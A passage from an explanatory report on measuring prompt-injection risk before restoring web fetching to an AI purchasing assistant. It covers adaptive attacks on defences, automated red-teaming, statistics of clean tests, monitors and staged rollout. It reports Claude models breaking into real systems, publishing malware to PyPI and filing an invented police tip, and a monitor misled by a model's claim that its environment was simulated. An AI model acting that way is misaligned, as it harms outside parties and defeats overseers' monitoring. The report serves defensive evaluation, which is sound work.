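| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

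These results differ greatly from earlier ones. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo with fixed attacks, and Data Sentinel had reported that it missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, they also got success rates as low as 1%. The earlier researchers had therefore not necessarily made a mistake, but their tests were easier.

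These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, since Nasr and colleagues didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. The numbers also don't predict how often an ordinary web page would hijack an agent, because the attackers had ample computing power and the automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every try. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, and they concede that detectors still stop some unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic similarly says of its own adaptive tests that real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and are more likely to get caught if they try repeatedly. A supplier that emails the purchasing assistant every week is better placed than most attackers, because it can read the replies and adjust its next email.

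All twelve defences depend on a model either resisting hostile text or recognising it. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, or plain limits on where an agent can send data, so their results are no evidence against either. For defences like the twelve tested, a deployer should give almost no weight to a low hijacking rate measured only against a public list of attacks.

### Defences published since

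PIPETTE, a training method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, has done better. It grew out of a finding that a model trained on a larger collection of attacks can be easier to hijack. According to Help Net Security, the team ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then trained a version of the model on each collection and tested both versions with three new kinds of attack on 40 difficult tasks. In its worst result, the version trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

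The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in different words, so thousands of successful attacks may amount to only a few techniques. The same pattern appeared in three of the team's four comparisons. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the team used 40 tasks and chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them. Still, a buyer has reason to ask a vendor how many different techniques its "thousands of attacks" contained.

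PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It then trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%). The trained agent completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) for the original agent.

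This is much better than the rates above 90% in the table, but the two aren't directly comparable because PIPETTE's developers chose the attackers, the models were small, and the adaptive attacks that Help Net Security describes were automated. Human competitors broke every defence that Nasr and colleagues gave them, including some that automated search broke less often. PIPETTE would need to withstand a similar test before a deployer could rely on it alone.

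### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic publishes separate results for coding, for operating a computer through its screen and for browsing. The share of attempts that succeed is roughly the risk from one attempt, and the share of scenarios broken is the risk from many. These figures, from the July 2026 card, are for models with extended thinking on:

| Use | Model | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded: without → with safeguards | Scenarios broken: without → with safeguards |
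|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |

In the first four rows, the only safeguards are probes, Anthropic's term for checks on incoming tool results. The browsing rows use auto mode, which also blocks dangerous actions. That may partly explain why auto mode had a larger effect, but the tests differ in other ways too.

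Opus 5 resisted adaptive attacks better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, which is real progress. The coding result may overstate its resistance somewhat, because the attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. The computer-use test is small, and attackers broke one more Opus 4.8 scenario with safeguards on than without them, probably by chance. No attacks succeeded in browsing with auto mode, which is encouraging, but ten attempts per environment can't establish that the true rate is zero. In August, Zenity presented working attacks on Claude's browser extension, though not necessarily on the same model or settings.

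A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Without safeguards, Anthropic's Mythos 5 let through 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Attackers never succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A manufacturer deciding whether to grant a web tool therefore shouldn't rely on a good coding score.

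OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are harder to interpret, because two tests rank its three versions in opposite order. OpenAI updated the model's system card on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success rates of indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, the flagship, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest. On the IPI benchmark, which Anthropic reported, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. In a single attempt, they succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol, close to OpenAI's own figure.

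Anthropic's models were hijacked much less often on the IPI benchmark. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. However, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, discusses these results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). He thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

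*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores for two newer OpenAI models, 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If the scores are the share of attacks resisted, the attack success rates are 2.87% and 4.20%. The figures come from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, so they are weaker evidence than the card itself, and Cross doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI's system card for its flagship GPT-6 Astra describes that model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a deployer can't calculate expected loss from that description.

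VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found no published prompt-injection test for Google's Gemini 3.x models. It found only one for GPT-5.5, which covers connectors to outside services and gives a single score against known attacks. PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only known one on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model. PromptArmor is promoting its own benchmark, so the claim needs independent confirmation. A model with no published hijacking rate isn't necessarily easy to hijack, but the deployer has to do all the testing.

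### Automated attackers and human testers

OpenAI searches for weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attacks. The attacker writes hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on that text and returns a record of everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The attacker uses this record to revise the text, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a serious attack may take many steps and show no sign of success until the last one. Access to the agent's reasoning also gives the company an advantage over outsiders, who can't see it.

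OpenAI says this attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had described. OpenAI did not give the attacker's success rate before or after it trained the agent against the new attacks. Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful injections.

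OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trained against a varied group of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid hijack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then tested it on an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

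Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite nine months earlier. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. Differences between the studies could explain this. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search used existing models. Their human figure also counts a scenario as broken if any one of a large crowd of participants succeeded. Neither comparison shows whether people or machines are better attackers in general, and OpenAI's is a developer's test of its own product.

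GPT-Red can also attack systems it doesn't fully know. OpenAI had it attack the AI agent running an Andon Labs vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This test is closer to the purchasing assistant's situation than most benchmarks are, because the target was a working business agent with authority over prices and orders.

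OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own message. It also says the training did not make the model less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests. But a low failure rate against the attacker a model trained on is weak evidence about other attackers. Indirect attacks written by people for the IPI benchmark succeeded against the same model 20% of the time within 15 attempts. Because direct and indirect attacks are different problems, the difference between the two rates doesn't show exactly how much GPT-Red misses, but the second rate is much more relevant to a deployer whose agent reads web pages.

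Automated attackers can make many attempts, keep going for a long time and rerun the whole test every time the agent changes. People seem better at finding approaches that no one built into the tool. Public competitions add variety because many people try different ideas, and organisers can pick out the attacks that work on several models. Shade, the Gray Swan tool behind Anthropic's coding and computer-use figures, combines automated search and reinforcement learning with human insight. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly which defences they face. The manufacturer can do this cheaply by giving a few skilled people its test copy of the assistant, a description of every limit on it and several days to try to extract a made-up price from it.

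## How much evidence is enough to restore a tool

Suppose the manufacturer has hardened its purchasing assistant and wants to restore web fetching. The page that caused the price leak no longer works on the assistant, a few skilled testers have tried new attacks and failed, and nobody has noticed a leak since. This is some evidence that restoring the tool is safe, but it may be much less than is needed to put the price data at risk again.

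### Six kinds of evidence

A sensible ranking starts with evidence that holds whatever an attacker writes, and ends with evidence about attacks that everyone already knows:

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damage stays small when testers control the assistant | The worst a hijack can do, whatever text caused it | Whether the limits stay in place |
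| 2 | Outsiders repeat the tests | The result doesn't depend on the deployer's own methods or hopes | Anything the outsiders couldn't reach or didn't try |
| 3 | Fresh adaptive attacks fail | Hijacks are rare against attackers about as good as the testers | Better or more persistent attackers |
| 4 | Monitors stop planted attacks in time | Some hijacks would end before they did harm | Attacks unlike the planted ones |
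| 5 | Someone found the cause and fixed it | One route is closed | Other routes, and whether the diagnosis was right |
| 6 | Past attacks fail when replayed | The fix works on the cases it was made for | Almost everything else |

A diagnosis ranks low as evidence because a cause inside a model is hard to establish. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had hijacked the models. A configuration error had left them with internet access, although their instructions said they had none. An engineer can fix such an error and check the fix. It was much harder to explain why the models kept attacking despite signs that their targets were real. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they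 were in a simulation. In September it attributed them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and said it had found no single root cause for this bias.

The same difference applies to the manufacturer. An engineer can remove a cause such as "the email tool accepted any recipient", but training can only make the model less likely to mistake a planted passage for part of its job. When the fix is a limit outside the model, testers can check it directly, which provides evidence of the first kind in the table.

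### Why replay is the weakest

In a replay, testers give the repaired assistant the same page that hijacked the old one. Failure shows that the fix doesn't work, but success is only weak evidence that it does, because the engineers built the fix with that page in front of them. A filter that blocked only the page's exact wording would pass. A replay is therefore more useful as a first test than as a final one. It also catches old faults that return. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers release agents in stages and keep "regression packs" of the failures they discover.

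A perfect score on replayed incidents can overstate how well safeguards work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* covers a further set of incidents, which Anthropic reported in October 2026. The company said its detection and blocking tools had stopped every reported case in testing, but it had been updating those tools in response to the same cases. It still kept live internet access restricted in its internal evaluations.

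Anthropic's September experiments show how misleading a replay can be. The researchers took transcripts of what a model read, wrote and did during the incidents, and had newer models continue from a chosen point. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had decided to upload malicious software to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time it started from that decision, but it almost always proceeded from a decision point in another incident. When the researchers simulated a similar hacking exercise from the beginning, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs.

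These rates are not directly comparable. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in the simulation, and Opus 5 did harm there only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Still, anyone who had seen only the first replay would have thought the problem was gone. Anthropic warns against relying on these replays, which begin with another model's actions and mostly sample a single further turn.

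A short replay can also make a weak fix look strong. The researchers inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered into Mythos 5's transcript. The model stopped at once in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If a manufacturer only adds a warning to its assistant's instructions, the warning might work in a brief replay and fail during a long task.

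### The rule of three

Fresh attacks can put a number on the risk, even if every one of them fails. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown probability p of hijacking the assistant, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean test would be. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set the probability of a clean test to 5%:

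(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a test of this size would produce no successes at most 5% of the time.

In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to treat a complication they have never seen as impossible. Their paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gives the rule for n above 30. A University of York statistics note uses a stricter version, in which the limit is the event rate that would leave only a 2.5% chance of a clean test. This raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

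The purchasing assistant's target rate follows from the expected-loss formula, which multiplies hostile pages met, attack success rate and loss per hijack. Suppose the manufacturer will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a month. With the price database in reach, the assistant meets 2 hostile pages a month and each hijack costs $200,000, so

2 × p × $200,000 ≤ $1,000

p ≤ 0.25%

To support a rate of 0.25%, the testers need 3/0.0025 = 1,200 attempts without a success. The York version would require about 1,475.

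If one attempt succeeds, the testers can't fix that hole and count the other 1,199 as clean. The repaired assistant is a different system, so its count starts again at zero. They could instead leave the assistant as it is and run a longer test, which might show that the success was a rare one:

| Successful attacks | Upper limit on the rate after 1,200 attempts | Attempts needed to support 0.25% |
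|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 1 | 0.40% | 1,900 |
| 2 | 0.52% | 2,520 |
| 3 | 0.65% | 3,100 |

The manufacturer should choose the number of attempts before the test begins. Testers who stop whenever the running total looks good will approve an unsafe assistant more than 5% of the time.

### What 1,200 clean attempts don't cover

A rate of 0.25% applies to one attempt, and an attacker may have many. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

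1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

A supplier whose website the assistant visits 40 times a month gets 480 tries in a year, which gives it about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. If all 40 visits encounter a planted passage, the expected loss is $20,000 a month instead of $1,000, which exceeds the manufacturer's budget. To keep an attacker with 100 tries below a 5% chance of success, the manufacturer would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

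The calculation also assumes that each attempt is a separate piece of evidence. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists three conditions for the rule: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Attacks on an agent usually violate at least two of them.

Testers can easily produce 1,200 attempts by writing 20 attacks and rewording each one 60 times. If the assistant resists the idea behind an attack, it will probably resist most of the rewordings. In the extreme case, all 60 versions succeed or fail together, and the test contains only 20 observations. The exact limit is then

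p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

At that rate, the expected loss would be about $56,000 a month. Anthropic notes a similar problem in its experiments, where repeatedly sampling a model from the same point in a transcript adds little precision because the results are highly correlated.

Real tests usually lie somewhere between 20 observations and 1,200. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of attempts as

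n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 60 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 attempts are worth about 174. That limits the rate to about 1.7%, and the expected loss to about $6,900 a month.

If every attack in the test fails, the correlation can't be estimated because the results don't vary. The manufacturer could run the same attacks on the old, unprotected assistant and see whether the successes cluster by attack.

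The probability isn't constant either, since an adaptive attacker's hundredth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The rule also doesn't cover techniques the testers never thought of. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Why it is easier to prove a smaller loss

The number of clean attempts depends on the loss per hijack as much as on the attacks. If H is the number of hostile pages a month, L the loss per hijack and B the acceptable monthly loss, the rule of three requires about

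n = 3 × H × L / B

Reducing L therefore reduces the testing in proportion. The manufacturer might limit the price lookup so that a hijack exposes one competitor's prices instead of all of them, or remove competitors' prices from the assistant's reach entirely. With invented losses for each arrangement, the requirement changes like this:

| What a hijacked assistant can reach | Loss per hijack | Highest acceptable rate | Clean independent attempts needed |
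|---|---|---|---|
| The whole price database | $200,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| One competitor's prices | $20,000 | 2.5% | About 120 |
| No competitor's prices | $2,000 | 25% | 11 |

In the last row, the exact formula gives 11, while the rule of three, an approximation, gives 12. The 20 attacks with 60 rewordings each were nearly useless as evidence when the whole database was within reach, but they are now enough. Even if they count as only 20 observations, they bound the rate at 14%, so the expected loss is at most about $560 a month.

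A few weeks of testing can't establish that hijacks are extremely rare, but it can establish that they are uncommon. That is enough if each hijack does little damage, which is the strongest reason to limit the damage hijacks can do as well as their frequency.

The manufacturer still has to check that the loss is small. The best way is to assume the hijack has already happened and have a tester take the place of the language model. The tester calls the assistant's tools directly, with the same permissions, and tries to do as much damage as possible. The tester looks for competitors' prices in the database and in shared files, tries to email an outside address, and puts a made-up price into a web request. No injection has to work first, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasively the testers write.

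Such a test is also far easier to finish than a search for new attacks, because a planted passage can be worded in any way, while the email tool has a limited set of inputs and an engineer can inspect the code that checks the recipient.

The tester has to try to break each limit, not just read the settings. In all four incidents Anthropic assessed, everyone involved could have cited the statement that the models had no internet access. A single request to an outside website would have shown it was false.

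### Monitors that stop an attack in time

A monitor can reduce the loss if it detects a hijack before the harmful action takes effect. To test one, the deployer plants attacks that are known to work and counts how many the monitor stops before they do harm. After Mythos 5 published its malicious package, PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The purchasing assistant could leak the prices in a single email, so a monitor that reviews messages every hour could help investigate the theft but couldn't prevent it.

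In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its earlier incidents. However, this test was another replay of past incidents, and Anthropic built the monitors after discovering them.

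The results are more informative for monitors that Anthropic had not built for this failure, which it ran on the transcripts of three incidents. A single denial rate would hide how much the results varied for auto mode, which blocks dangerous tool calls. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of the older Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's, possibly because that transcript looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions permit.

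A second monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor had judged its actions as if this were true. An attacker might exploit the same weakness by planting text that leads the purchasing assistant to write that the buyer has approved sharing the prices. Testers should include attacks that supply an innocent explanation, and run the monitor with and without the agent's reasoning.

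The manufacturer also can't simply multiply a monitor's catch rate by the assistant's resistance, because an attack subtle enough to fool the assistant is probably better than average at fooling the monitor too. Suppose a monitor stops half of all planted hijacks. For the manufacturer to accept a hijack rate of 0.5% instead of 0.25%, and so need only 600 clean attempts, the monitor would also have to stop half of the attacks that fool the assistant. When Nasr and colleagues attacked systems that combined several detectors, they still got through.

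### Why clean logs are weak evidence

If web fetching has been off for six months, the assistant could not have been attacked through web pages, so the absence of such attacks from its logs is not evidence that the tool is safe. If the tool had been on, the assistant would have met about 12 hostile pages at a rate of 2 a month. Even if it were clear from the logs that all 12 attacks failed, the true success rate could be as high as 22%. Collecting 1,200 observations at that pace would take fifty years.

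A clean log also counts as evidence only if someone searched the right records and recognised what they contained. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows that this is hard even for a company with unusual resources.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. The search missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting files for METR, an AI testing organisation engaged to investigate, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

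The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. In October, Anthropic reported more cases from a broader review, including a police tip form that a model had submitted with invented information. According to Asianet Newsable, the company considered these much less severe. Finding no new incidents of one kind therefore does not rule out incidents of another kind.

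The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that finding an incident from January still took until August. A manufacturer has far fewer records, but its reviewers face a similar problem because a stolen price would be sent in an ordinary email.

The manufacturer can test its log reviewers the way it tests the people who approve emails, by planting staged hijacks for them to find. If they find half, 12 clean encounters count as only about 6. A log review is still worth doing, because finding a single real hijack would be strong evidence against restoring the tool.

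The METR episode also shows why outside checks rank so high. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing for METR's investigation. Its agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. A manufacturer could likewise let a security firm choose which logs to read and which attacks to try, since a firm that only reruns the manufacturer's own test will miss whatever the manufacturer missed.

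### A safety case for web fetching

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It supports a main claim with narrower claims, and each of those with evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that the traditional method fits AI poorly because it relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. An agent's boundaries change whenever someone adds a tool, and its model may change every few months. A safety case for an agent therefore has to specify the exact model, tools and limits it covers.

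For the purchasing assistant, the main claim might be that it can fetch delivery pages for suppliers in the company's records, and that hijacks through those pages will cost less than $1,000 a month on average. The supporting claims, with invented test results, could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked assistant can't obtain competitors' prices | The database answers only about the supplier whose email the assistant is handling. Testers with the assistant's credentials made 300 other requests, and it refused them all | The same prices in a file or old email that the assistant can read |
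| It can't send data to an address an attacker chooses | The fetch tool accepts only a supplier's name, and the email tool only replies to the current message. Testers tried other recipients, links and images | An attacker who controls a supplier's email account |
| A hijack costs at most $2,000 | A buyer approves any reply that accepts a price or places an order. Purchasing staff estimated the cost of a wrong delivery time or an embarrassing message | Buyers who approve replies without reading them |
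| Fewer than 25% of attacks succeed | Outside testers who knew all the limits tried 20 different techniques, with many revisions of each, and none worked | A new technique that works often |
| The tool is worth having | With web fetching, the assistant completed 46 of 50 supplier tasks | A cheaper source of delivery times |

These claims rest on different kinds of argument. The first two are that certain actions are impossible, which testers can check by attempting them. The third depends on people's judgement of what a mistake would cost. The fourth is statistical. If all four hold, the expected loss is at most 2 × 14% × $2,000, or about $560 a month.

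The table also shows two weaknesses in the case for restoring the tool. The $2,000 estimate matters as much as the hijack rate, and no security test can confirm it. The assumption of 2 hostile pages a month is too low if a supplier plants text on every page. But a supplier could no longer obtain its competitors' prices that way, and one that wanted to mislead the manufacturer about delivery times could post a false date instead.

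The case covers only web pages. Supplier email can still contain a prompt injection, and the assistant can still make mistakes. Some of the limits help with these risks too. For example, an assistant that can't look up competitors' prices can't disclose them as a bargaining move.

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved and can become attached to their own argument. The manufacturer should ask someone else to challenge the last column of the table, and give that person the authority to refuse approval, so that it finds any flaws before it restores the tool. Anthropic's explanation of its incidents, for example, changed between July and September after its researchers tested that explanation more thoroughly.

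### Whether any test can be enough

Some security specialists would argue that no number of failed attacks in testing can justify giving one agent access to untrusted text, valuable secrets and a way to send them out. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues point out that real attackers will always invent attacks unlike those in a test. A low measured attack success rate might then do more harm than good, by leading a deployer to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

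Some attacks are hard to recognize. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) includes instructions for generating messages that give the agent reasons to act, such as that a real person is waiting or that sending a message merely completes the job. These messages contain no false claims of approval, impersonation or common injection phrases. For example, a supplier's page could say that the supplier can match a competitor's offer faster if the customer includes the competing quote. A helpful assistant might comply, and a tester might hesitate to call that a hijack.

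The arithmetic supports this view when losses are large. If a hijacked agent could make payments that cost the company $20 million, the same $1,000 budget would allow a rate of only 0.0025%. Showing a rate that low would take 120,000 clean independent attempts, which is more than any team could devise.

The main reply is that withholding a tool has drawbacks too. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that narrow access reduces autonomy and adds overhead. In the purchasing example, the manufacturer loses $16,000 a month in staff time while web fetching stays off. The restriction may not even provide the intended safety, because if buyers respond by pasting suppliers' pages into their requests, planted text will still reach the assistant.

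That cost justifies taking some risk, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. If the assistant could fetch any page, read every price and write to any address, the manufacturer would have no realistic way to show through testing that the possible loss was acceptable, and the pessimists would be right about that combination. But the manufacturer could still restore a fetch tool that accepts only a supplier's name if the assistant can't access competitors' prices, because a few good testers could gather the evidence needed.

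## Restoring a tool in stages, and when to withdraw it again

A fetch tool that accepts only a supplier's name may pass every test and still go wrong on live websites, so the manufacturer has good reason to restore it gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to increase agents' access and autonomy in phases, and to keep evaluating the agents to know when to extend their access and when to cut it back.

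### Four stages for web fetching

For the purchasing assistant, the plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | Access | Evidence needed to move on | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | Copies of suppliers' sites, made-up prices and no outside connection | The safety case holds, the monitor stops 60 of 60 staged hijacks, and the off switch works in a drill | A made-up competitor's price gets out. Engineers repair the fault and the count starts again |
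| 2. Short allowlist | Live delivery pages of ten suppliers, no price database, and a buyer sends every reply | The assistant finds the right delivery time in at least 180 of 200 jobs | A request reaches any other site: back to stage 1 |
| 3. Small share of real work | A random 5% of supplier jobs. The assistant can look up only the current supplier's prices, and a buyer approves any reply that accepts a price or places an order | The monitor stops another 60 of 60 staged hijacks, this time mixed in with live work | The monitor misses one: back to stage 1. The assistant sends a supplier a wrong price: back to stage 2 |
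| 4. General use | All supplier jobs, with the same limits | Monthly test pages, and a retest after any relevant change | Any event above, or a change that nobody retested |

After a real hijack at any stage, the manufacturer should switch the tool off until it knows what happened.

In the test copy, testers can attack freely because there is nothing to steal. The second stage adds live websites, which redirect visitors, change their layout and go offline in ways that a copy doesn't. The third adds real prices, so testers can see for the first time how the assistant handles them alongside live pages. The manufacturer should pick the 5% at random, because results from only simple orders with friendly suppliers would be a poor guide to the other 95%.

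### Why quiet operation proves little

At 5% of its former traffic, the assistant makes 1,000 fetches a month. If 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example, it meets a hostile page about once in ten months. The chance that it meets none in three months is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

An assistant that every hostile page could hijack would therefore have about a 74% chance of getting through a three-month trial without an incident. If only 5% of attacks succeeded, the manufacturer would wait nearly 17 years, on average, for the first hijack.

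Hostile pages may be rarer still. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found planted instructions on 9,676 of about 1.2 billion crawled pages, or roughly 1 in 124,000. At that rate, 1,000 fetches a month would turn up one such page about every ten years. Many of the instructions were meant to keep AI systems from copying a site, not to attack the user. Across all its sources, the study found only 13 instructions meant to extract data. Like the other searches for known phrases, it will have missed some planted instructions.

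A month without incidents is better evidence about mistakes, because ordinary work gives the assistant many chances to make them. After 1,000 fetches, the buyers will know whether it reads delivery times correctly.

### Planting harmless test pages

The manufacturer has to stage attacks itself to learn about them within a reasonable time. It could add a fictitious supplier to its records and set up a website and mailbox for that supplier under its own control. An email from the supplier asks about an order, and the assistant looks up the delivery page, which contains planted instructions to reply with the price of a part from a competitor, also fictitious. Any reply goes to the manufacturer's own mailbox, so even a successful hijack does no harm.

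Testers can use the pages to measure both how often the assistant follows the passage and how often the monitor stops it when it does. The second is harder because a well-hardened assistant rarely follows the passage, which leaves few hijacks for the monitor to stop. If the assistant followed 5% of the passages, testers would need about 1,200 pages to produce 60 hijacks. A method that needs fewer pages is to give some of the invented supplier's jobs to the old version of the assistant, which such pages still hijack, and see whether the monitor stops it. The limits on the tools stay in place, so an attempt the monitor misses still gets nothing.

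If the monitor catches all 60 planted attacks, its miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This bound applies only to similar attacks, so the testers should vary both the position and the content of the passages they plant. About 70% of the instructions in the web study were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. If the fetch tool passes these parts to the model, the testers should put some of the passages there.

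The invented supplier needs an ordinary-looking order history, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. The people who review replies also shouldn't know which supplier is invented.

With 60 planted attacks, a month at 5% of traffic contains about 600 times as many attacks as the assistant would be expected to meet by chance. The third stage can therefore end when the tests are complete, without waiting for real attackers. Testing should continue in general use, because a monitor can get worse after an update. If the manufacturer stages 20 hijacks a month and the miss rate rises to 10%, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one miss that month.

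### How Anthropic and Brave staged their releases

Anthropic and the browser company Brave have each staged the release of a riskier tool, an agent that clicks and types on live websites. In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers a Chrome extension that let its Claude model operate the browser. It wanted outside users because, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way hostile text appears in practice. The extension could not open financial, adult or pirated-content sites, and it asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

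Anthropic had tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in an experimental mode that let it act with fewer confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in a tab's title, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to 0%. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent was wise without completely reliable protection. The default settings required more confirmations, so pilot users who used them and read what they approved faced less risk than in the tested mode.

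The dates up to December 2025 in this table come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025):

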